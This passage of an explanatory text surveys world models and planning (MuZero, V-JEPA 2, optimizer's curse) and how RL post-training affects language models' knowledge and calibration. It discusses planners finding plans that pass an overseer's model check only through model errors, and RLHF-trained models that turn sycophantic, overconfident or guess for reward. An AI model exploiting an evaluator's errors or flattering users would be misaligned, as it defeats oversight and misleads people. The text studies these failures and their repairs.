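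The problem is still open. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews several families of solutions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the two objectives as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable". The mismatch is often tolerable for a single fixed task but becomes serious when the environment changes.

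### Which errors matter

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the coloured maze. A simulated robot must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the numbers that describe its world matter for this task, and six, including a colour, do not. The researchers built 48 models by adding chosen amounts of noise to the true laws of the world, and trained seven more from data. They paired all 55 with the same kind of planner.

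A model's total error was a poor predictor of how well the robot did, with a rank correlation of only −0.25. Error on the six relevant numbers was a much better predictor, at −0.84. Two models with almost the same total error had success rates of 97% and 37%.

In a second task, the colour determined which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with a noisy colour succeeded 82% of the time, down from 97% on the original task. A model with similar noise on a number that didn't matter in either task stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly larger.

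The seven learned models complicate this result, because neither measure of error ranked them reliably. The model trained on all twelve numbers gave a success rate of 75%. The model that left out the irrelevant ones gave only 4%, even though it had the smallest error on the relevant ones. The researchers attribute this to its imagined runs drifting away from anything in its training data. A network that learns from data may depend on an irrelevant colour in ways its designer did not expect, although in theory a model loses nothing by ignoring it.

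A model can also make good short-term predictions and still lead to bad plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one world model. When the goal was far away, planning with the two versions that had the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions, though differences in how much of the past they used could also explain this. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) suggests one reason for such failures. Training checks the prediction only for the action the system took, but a planner has to compare that action with others the system did not take.

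### How MuZero's model judges other plans

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is accurate enough to evaluate and improve plans. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in versions without randomness. They then compared the rewards each model predicted with those the real game gave for the same actions.

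For MuZero's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps, or five in Breakout). The models were therefore not value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

Next, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted reward. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. These errors limit how far a planner can improve by searching with the current model.

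The last experiment removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all actions as equally promising at first. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much less well than with the true rules of the game. With the guidance restored, searching with the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues concluded that the policy network both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. A new planner that favored different actions would lose this protection.

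This last experiment was a hard test because the researchers replaced the value network with random play inside the model, for up to 128 imagined steps in Lunar Lander, although training had used ten. It also does not show how much of the failure comes from MuZero's loss. Lambert and colleagues trained models to predict the next state, and those trained only on data from the controller's own runs were also inaccurate outside that data. MuZero's goal limits its knowledge by determining both which situations it sees and what it has to learn from them. He and colleagues did not try to separate these effects.

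### Adding prediction back

Many later systems add a loss for prediction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, for example, how EfficientZero extends MuZero with a *self-prediction* loss. This loss trains the dynamics network to predict a next hidden state that matches the encoder's output for the real next observation.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added several such losses to MuZero, including one for reconstructing images. The losses improved its play on new levels of games it had already learned. They helped less when a robot arm had to do new tasks with new reward functions, which is the kind of reuse that separation would allow.

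The two kinds of loss can also conflict when the world is random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues found in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that MuZero's loss is biased if the model makes random predictions. Suppose that getting through a door is worth 1, staying outside is worth 0, and the door opens 80% of the time. A correct random model predicts "open" 80% of the time, independently of what the door does. Prediction and reality then disagree 32% of the time, so the average squared error is 0.32. A model in which the door always opens has an average squared error of 0.2, so minimizing the loss selects the wrong model. Voelcker and colleagues correct the bias by drawing several predictions and subtracting their variance from the loss.

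The original MuZero avoids the bias because its dynamics network always gives the same output for the same input. It can predict a hidden state with a value of 0.8, the right average, but like the office robot's average floor, this state corresponds to neither outcome. A self-prediction loss pushes the network towards the average of the possible next hidden states. The value of that average state equals the average of the states' values only if value is a linear function of the hidden state (plus a constant), so the best prediction of the next hidden state may not be the best one for planning.

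A prediction loss also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep everything a later planner needs. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, used a model based on DreamerV3, a system that learns partly by reconstructing its observations. Each image showed four useful quantities and a distracting pattern that varied much more. The hidden state captured only 10% of the variation in the four quantities when the model was trained to predict one value, and 76.5% when it was trained to predict all four. The number of quantities the model kept matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. In other tests, reconstruction alone was enough to preserve quantities that were visible in every image.

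In the coloured maze, image reconstruction would therefore probably preserve the colour of the walls, which fill most of the view. It might still lose a small key on the floor, because it preserves things according to how prominent they look rather than how much they matter to a later planner.

*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) instead separates reconstruction from reward prediction and lets the reward depend only on a set of explicit symbols. Its model can adapt to a new reward without new experience if the same symbols can express that reward. Results for reconstruction in general are mixed. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), which also covers models trained without any reward, found strong transfer to new tasks both with and without reconstruction, depending on the type of input and the training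 method.

### What an overseer can check

Developers can check MuZero's reward forecasts against real play. Evidence from He and colleagues suggests that these forecasts are most reliable for a few steps ahead and for actions close to those MuZero would take anyway. If a plan earns less reward than forecast, the forecast was wrong. If it earns the forecast reward but does harm, the goal was bad. When the forecast is wrong, though, developers still cannot tell which fact about the world is wrong in the model.

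A hidden state has no stated meaning, so developers cannot compare it directly with the facts. They can train a *probe*, a small separate program, to read a fact such as wall colour from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the encoder has recorded the colour. But Vakalis notes that a model can contain a quantity and still update it incorrectly, so the developers would also have to run the probe on imagined states several steps ahead. If the probe fails, the model may lack the colour or store it in a form that the probe cannot read.

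The most serious gap is that an overseer who vets plans with the model could miss harms that never affected the reward in training. For example, if flooding a room never changed the score, the model can forecast an excellent score for a plan that floods one without representing the water. Developers can fix this by penalising such harms during training, but only those they have thought of beforehand.

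## World models trained without a goal and then frozen

MuZero's rewards shape what its model learns, but some developers train a world model without any reward, freeze it, and supply a goal only when the system starts to plan. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes this design, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The world model predicts where each candidate plan would lead, a separate cost module scores the predictions, and a planner carries out the first step of the best plan before planning again. The same world model can then be used for many tasks without retraining.

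Because the model's weights no longer change, the planner's goal cannot alter what the model contains. But the goal still determines which predictions the planner relies on, and planners tend to rely on overly optimistic ones.

### Video first, then a robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies this approach to real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Training hides parts of each video. An encoder with up to a billion parameters turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor fills in the numbers for the hidden parts. The loss compares these predictions with the encoder's own output for the hidden parts rather than with pixels, so the system can ignore details it cannot predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

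An encoder could make this prediction task trivial by producing the same output for every video. To prevent that, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that is not itself trained to make prediction easier.

Internet video shows what happened but not what commands caused it. For the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. Each action is seven numbers describing changes in the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. Given the current view and an action, the predictor estimates the encoder's output for the view a quarter of a second later. The recordings include both failures and successes, and the researchers used no labels for reward, task or success. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC.

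To set a goal, a user supplies a photograph of the desired result. Let $z_g$ be the encoder's output for that photograph, $z_k$ its output for the current view, and $s_k$ the present position of the hand. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\left\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\rVert_1,$$

the total absolute difference between the predicted view and the goal. The goal enters only through $z_g$. A new photograph changes the plan but not the encoder or the predictor $P$.

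The search uses the *cross-entropy method*. It draws several hundred action sequences at random, keeps those with the best predicted scores, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The arm carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

### Results on two robots

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded actions. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the same collection of arm recordings. These are the average success rates, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory:

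| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, people supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, so they did some of the planning. The comparison with Octo shows that a frozen model can support good control, but it does not show how much freezing helped, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

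Another baseline, Cosmos, also learns without a goal but predicts whole video frames. In one laboratory, it reached target positions in 80% of trials but failed every attempt to grasp a cup or to place either object. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds even though it compared ten times as many candidates.

Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, report that an improved encoder raised success in real-robot grasping by 20 percentage points. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that this successor had an overall success rate of 35.2% on a set of simulated arm tasks, against 86.1% for a model that structures its predictions around objects. V-JEPA 2.1 never succeeded at placing an object. Replacing only its predictor raised the overall rate to 58.3%, so much of the weakness lay outside the encoder.

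### What goal-free training leaves out

Training without a reward still involves choices about what matters. Assran and colleagues filtered a large collection of YouTube videos by their similarity to four datasets of human activities, such as cooking and handling objects. They also tuned by hand how often training drew on each source. The filtering improved the encoder's average score on recognition tests by 1.4 points. The researchers made these choices with a range of uses in mind, but no particular robot task.

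The training objective also influences which facts the model learns. Ignoring unpredictable leaves is sensible for a robot that moves cups but might not be for one that prunes trees. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that correctly give different images different numbers but still omit physical quantities that planning requires. Training the encoder to predict those quantities as well improved planning, but someone had to know which quantities to include.

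Even if the encoder keeps everything relevant, the planner may minimize the wrong quantity. When the task is to move an object, success depends on the object's position and orientation. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that the distance between two encodings may not reflect how close the object is to where it should be. The plan can then be bad even though the model's knowledge is correct, because the system has translated the goal poorly into the model's terms.

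### Collecting data for any later goal

How much more data does a system need if nobody tells it the goal? Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for worlds with a finite list of states. Their agent first explores without a reward. Afterwards, someone reveals a reward, and the agent must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one without collecting more data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the number of episodes it needs grows at most in proportion to

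$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less when $\varepsilon$ is small. The data then suffice for any number of rewards. The agent gets this coverage by setting itself artificial goals. It rewards itself for reaching one state, learns to get there as often as possible, and then does the same for the next.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that the best possible methods need more data when the reward is unknown, by a factor of $S$, the number of states. With ten times as many states, an agent needs about ten times as much data if it knows its reward and about a hundred times as much if it does not.

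An example with a single action shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose the action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and a model estimates those probabilities from 10,000 trials. If someone chooses 50 states before the trials and gives each a reward of 1, the model's estimate of the expected reward is typically off by 0.004. If they instead wait until after the trials and reward the states that came up more often than expected, the estimate is too high by about 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.004 takes 100 times as many trials, a factor equal to the number of states.

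Training without a goal requires less extra data if developers know something about the later goals. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a method for when the reward will come from a list of $N$ candidates. Its data requirement grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$, and only with the logarithm of $N$, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles the requirement. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that when transitions and rewards depend linearly on $d$ known features, the requirement grows as $d^2$ whether or not the agent knows its reward. But those features have to describe everything that any later reward could depend on.

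None of these guarantees covers V-JEPA 2-AC, which learned from existing recordings and did not explore. Its encoder represents a single view with about 360,000 numbers, so listing every possible state is impossible. The theory still supports the basic idea, because it shows that a system that can explore thoroughly can learn enough for any goal with a known amount of exploration.

### What a system must remember to serve many goals

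Another theoretical argument concerns what a system has to store. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their proof shows only that the regulator's output is a function of the system's state. By that standard, a device that copies its input to its output would count as a model.

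Wentworth's own version adds memory and an unknown goal. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and later receives more data that determine which problem it has to solve. It must act optimally while keeping as little information as possible in the summary.

Suppose a navigator reads the weather reports in the morning and leaves the captain a short note. In the afternoon, the captain will choose between a channel that may be blocked and a detour. A blocked channel adds 10 hours to the trip, and the detour adds 3. If the probability of a blockage is $p$, the channel's expected delay is $10p$ hours, so the captain should use it when $p$ is below 0.3. The navigator only needs to write "above" or "below".

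If the detour could add anything from 0 to 10 hours, and nobody will know how much until the afternoon, the note has to include $p$ itself. For any two values of $p$, there is some detour time for which the choice between the channel and the detour depends on which value is correct. For 0.1 and 0.2, one such time is 1.5 hours. A note that did not distinguish the two values would sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

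The general proof has the same two halves. If two sets of early data lead to the same belief, the best response to every later problem is the same, so the shortest summary does not distinguish them. If they lead to different beliefs and the later problems are varied enough, the best response to at least one problem differs, so the summary must distinguish them. The summary therefore contains exactly the Bayesian posterior, in some encoding.

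This gives developers a reason to expect that preparing a system for many goals will make its knowledge less dependent on any one of them. But the belief covers only facts that some later problem depends on. If every problem concerns the channel, the note can leave out the colour of the lighthouse. Wentworth also assumes optimal decisions and a minimal summary, and a trained network may not satisfy either assumption.

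### How planning exploits a model's errors

A frozen model can be accurate on average and still lead to bad plans, because a planner picks whichever plan looks best, and a plan may look best only because the model is wrong about it. For example, a captain who picks the shortest route on a chart may hit a reef that the chart doesn't show. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the *optimizer's curse*.

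Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and the model's score for each has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that any one score exceeds 3.2 is about 0.0007, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about half. The highest-scoring plan therefore looks worth about 3.2. If the planner compared only 10 plans using the same model, the highest-scoring one would look worth about 1.5.

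Searching more plans can still help, even though the planner overestimates the value of the plan it picks. If the plans' true values vary with the same standard deviation as the errors, half of the best-looking plan's apparent value is real on average. The best-looking of 10 plans is then worth about 1.1, and the best-looking of 1,000 is worth about 2.3.

Searching more becomes harmful when the model makes large errors about rare plans. Suppose the model scores ordinary plans correctly, and their values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in a thousand is worth −10, but the model scores it 5. A planner that compares 10 plans has only a 1% chance of encountering one of these bad plans, and its choice is worth 1.4 on average. A planner that compares 1,000 has a 63% chance, and it almost always chooses a bad plan if it encounters one, so its choice is worth −5.1 on average. The error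 would barely show up in a test on randomly chosen plans.

### Longer searches, worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in three publicly released world models. One was DINO-WM, which predicts the output of a frozen image encoder. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The cross-entropy method drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers carried out its current plan after every round.

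The plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, but in only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. The predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones only about as well as chance.

The problem is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero.

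They traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and its prediction error on test data looked normal, so ordinary testing missed the mistake. But the model underestimated how far actions would move the agent's position, and the planner found large actions that exploited this.

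Replanning hides much of the damage. The same planner solved 88% of Wall problems when each search was limited to ten rounds and it planned a second time after a new observation. Replanning also helps V-JEPA 2-AC. In one reaching test, the action that scored best under the model's predictions was only about half as large as the correct one, but the arm still ended up within 4 cm of its target because it could correct itself at every step. Replanning helps less where a single bad action does irreversible harm.

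### From a wrong prediction to harm

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces how an error travels through a system. In its example, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop. The outcome becomes new data, which can affect later estimates and training.

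Freezing the model stops new data from changing its weights, but the robot's estimate of its current situation still depends on where its earlier plans took it.

Many of a world model's errors never affect an action. The survey calls an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant comparison between plans, such as which one is safest or whether one is allowed. This depends on the planner and the plans it considers, so a model's owners cannot test it once and vouch for it with every planner. On the Wall task with JEPA-WM, another of the models that Tian and colleagues tested, the cross-entropy method failed on 14% of the problems it had previously solved, while a different sampling planner failed on 32%.

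An overseer who uses a world model to vet plans faces a similar difficulty. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that such a check is more useful when the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates. *CriticJEPA* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that a frozen model could tell good plans from bad among proposals from a separate generator, but that its rankings were uninformative for plans that a search had optimized against the model itself. The overseer's model should therefore be more reliable if the planner cannot query it or train on its evaluations. A planner that can try many plans until one passes may find one that passes only because of an error in the model.

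### Repairs in the planner

Some repairs change only how the planner uses the frozen model. The simplest is to keep plans close to the training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the recordings. Tian and colleagues tried a similar limit and found that it helped on Wall but reduced success on two other tasks. On one of these, a cube-moving task, the harmful plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

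Pessimistic planning subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. A common method trains several models and penalises plans according to how much the models' scores differ. In the example with strange plans, suppose the scores for a strange plan have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting twice the standard deviation gives −3, so the planner chooses an ordinary plan instead. The method fails if all the models make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same wrong labels. The penalty also makes the planner reject good plans that are unfamiliar.

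Tian and colleagues developed a different penalty. A small extra network looks at two successive predicted states and estimates what total action would lead from one to the other. If the estimate does not match the planned actions, the plan is inconsistent with its own prediction, and the planner marks it down. These are the success rates on Wall after 30 rounds without replanning:

| Repair | What it changes | Success |
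|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range of the training data | Which plans the planner considers | 52% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | How the planner scores plans | 61% |
| Penalise mismatched actions | How the planner scores plans | 76% |
| Correct the position labels and retrain | The model | 82% |

None of these repairs makes the model's knowledge depend on the goal. The penalties resemble the pessimism of a risk-sensitive controller, which can stay inside the planner if the system keeps forecasts and penalties separate. Correcting the labels changes the model, but would make it more accurate for any goal.

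### Retraining on the planner's own data

Developers can also unfreeze the model and train it on plans whose outcomes it predicted wrongly. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues tested this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), using a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in whatever direction most reduces the predicted cost. They ran the resulting plans in a simulator, recorded what happened, and added those records to the training data. The success rate rose from 68% to 88% in a maze but stayed at 76% in an object-pushing task and at 80% in a task called Wall.

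This repair lets the goal influence the model again through the data, as the museum robot's choice of route did. The loss still measures only prediction accuracy, but the model improves mainly in the situations this planner reaches. If the model's capacity is limited, its accuracy elsewhere might fall.

Agrawal and colleagues had more success with a method that needs neither a goal nor a simulator. They changed the recorded actions and states slightly, in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model on the altered data. The success rate rose to 98% in the maze, 92% in the pushing task and 96% on Wall. They attribute the improvement to smoother predictions, which leave fewer false optima for the planner to get stuck in. They designed the method for one type of planner, so the model is adapted to how that planner searches, but not to a particular goal.

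*Stuck in Place* (2026) lists another standard remedy, matching the model's training objective to the control task. This brings the goal into training more directly, as in MuZero.

### Learning to predict and act together

Some developers have stopped separating the stages. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a single system trained to predict the next state and generate actions at the same time. Compared with earlier planners of the same family, success rates rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Planning was also 32 times faster. These gains show why developers might give up separation, but not how much separation reduces performance, because training the two together was only one of the changes.

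A system trained this way can still keep the goal out of its predictions. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) describes one called JEPA Dots in *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万*. Suppose a robot has a red cup and a blue cup in front of it. Picking up the red cup should have the same result whether the robot was told to take the red one or the blue one. When a system mixes the instruction into its general description of the scene, its prediction can change with the instruction.

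JEPA Dots prevents this by giving the instruction only to the branch that generates actions, not to the branch that predicts. The system has 39 million parameters and succeeded in 84.9% of trials on 40 tasks from its training. However, both branches share a visual encoder and train together. The instruction cannot change a prediction directly, but the tasks in the training data can still influence which visual details reach the predictor.

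## Language models trained to predict and then to act

JEPA Dots keeps the robot's instruction out of the branch that predicts, but most language models have no such branch. Their developers first train a network to predict text, then train the same weights to produce answers and actions that earn rewards. The first stage resembles the goal-free training of a world model, but developers do not freeze the weights afterward, so the second stage can change anything the network learned in the first.

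### One network, two kinds of training

In *pretraining*, the network reads a very large amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" in 80% of the training text and with "Sydney" in the rest. The average loss is lowest when the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8. The loss measures only how well the network predicts the text, although developers choose that text. The probabilities describe what people write, including their mistakes.

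*Post-training* usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the network learns to imitate example answers. In the *reinforcement learning* (RL) that follows, the network writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from an automatic check or from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RL based on human preferences is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

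Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses as

$$-E_{y\sim\beta}\left[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad -E_{y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\ln \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the network's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The answers come from an outside source $\beta$ in supervised fine-tuning (left) and from the network itself in RL (right), where $A$ measures how much better an answer scored than the other answers to the same prompt.

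RL also changes what the network's probabilities mean. Suppose that after pretraining it gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these are the true chances of each being right. If it picks answers at those rates, it will be right $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38\%$ of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 50% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the first probability towards 1. That is sensible for choosing an answer but misleading as a forecast, because the answer is still wrong half the time.

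It helps to separate the facts stored in the weights, what the model reports about those facts, and the evidence that comes from its own behaviour.

### Stored facts mostly survive

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used RL to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training questions. These are the shares of correct answers before and after RL:

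| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 63.5% → 69.9% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 49.4% → 59.9% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The models could not have learned the test facts from the RL questions, so most of the correct answers were probably in the weights already. To check this, the researchers drew up to 256 answers to each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. The models solved about as many questions with one or two answers after RL as with 16 or 32 before it. With 256 answers, most of the gap between the models before and after RL had closed. RL had mainly made the models more likely to produce facts that they could already produce occasionally.

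After RL, the models even gave correct answers to 6% to 13% of the questions for which the right answer had not appeared in 128 earlier attempts. This does not show that they learned new facts, because an answer with a probability of 0.5% has about an even chance of not appearing in 128 attempts. Part of the overall gain may also come from models guessing on questions they used to decline, since "I don't know" earns no reward and a guess sometimes does.

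Training on one task can also make a network worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with RL and some with supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. With RL, the benchmark scores stayed almost unchanged as the model improved at its new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar skill at the new task, but its benchmark scores fell much more. They fell most when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

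Shenfeld and colleagues propose that this is because RL changes the model's answers less than supervised training does. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "It's Canberra" 10% of the time and "Sydney" 60% of the time. If RL rewards both correct phrasings, it can remove "Sydney" and leave the other two in the same ratio, at 75% and 25%. Each correct answer is then 2.5 times as likely as before. If the answer in every supervised example is "It's Canberra", training makes that answer ten times as likely. *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, is $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$ for RL and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ for supervised training. They proved that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the distribution of answers that always earns the reward and has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

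Divergence on the new task, measured the other way round by averaging over the original model's answers, also predicted how much the model forgot. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test with images of handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models. In the digit test, training on supervised examples designed to keep the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than RL. The protection therefore comes from staying close to the original model, and rewards are only one way of doing that. If the pattern holds, a long course of RL that moved the model far from the original would lose this protection. The researchers don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

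### Learning only from its own answers

RL keeps the network close to the original model because it trains on answers the network already gives with some probability. The network therefore cannot learn from answers it never tries, much as a cautious controller learns nothing when its input is zero.

Yang and colleagues' method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. If all of them are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. When a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 92% of the time. This is probably why RL did not help on SimpleQA, where the models began with only about 4% of answers correct. Scarce rewards also limited the gains on Natural Questions. When the researchers gave credit only for answers that matched the reference word for word, Llama's score rose to 32.1% instead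 of 46.4%.

Rare successes are valuable. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on different parts of the data. Questions that the model had not answered correctly in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all of it. Over many rounds, the model produced some of the right answers, and RL made them steadily more likely.

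A deployed agent with a search engine decides which pages to open, so its task affects what evidence it collects, as the museum robot's goal did. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly would have reason to stop reading as soon as it could finish.

### Confidence after post-training

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the events it gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

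*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later found much the same when it measured calibration over the meanings of answers, counting different wordings of one answer together. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Reward is not the only possible cause of poor calibration, since pretrained models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The proposed explanation is that a model is calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, and a long chain of reasoning makes that hard.

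Rewards can cause overconfidence in at least two ways. One is through bias in the scoring. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes work by Leng and colleagues showing that reward models often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct, which trains the language model to sound confident. The shipping line that promotes navigators for successful voyages makes a similar mistake, though its promotions depend on how the voyages turn out.

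The other route is a reward for agreeing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that RLHF can increase *sycophancy*, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs. It also describes an experiment in which post-trained models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it. Because the answer was the same, the difference in confidence can't reflect a difference in the evidence.

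Developers can repair some of this by changing the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives an answer and a numerical confidence, and part of the reward comes from a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to an honest probability. One such rule penalizes the model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

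This penalty does not tempt the model to choose worse answers. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which is highest for the likeliest answer. In the experiments, ordinary RL hurt calibration, while the new reward improved it and kept accuracy high. The damage therefore comes at least partly from what developers choose to reward. The remedy needs questions that someone can mark as right or wrong, which is hard to arrange for many of the forecasts an overseer would want. (Scientist AI, a proposal for a safer kind of system, would avoid outcome rewards altogether.)

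Another remedy comes closer to keeping a separate estimator. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* mentions a method that corrects a post-trained model's confidence using its pretrained version, which is still well calibrated.

### Guessing is a policy

A model can also decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer when

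$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A model should always guess if there is no penalty for mistakes, but with a penalty of $c = 1$, it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right should therefore guess under the first scheme and decline under the second, although its belief is the same. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, argues that the usual scheme, which has no penalty, gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question.

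The firm's own benchmark subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This fraction measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one, so a model that knows very little can score a perfect 0% by declining every question.

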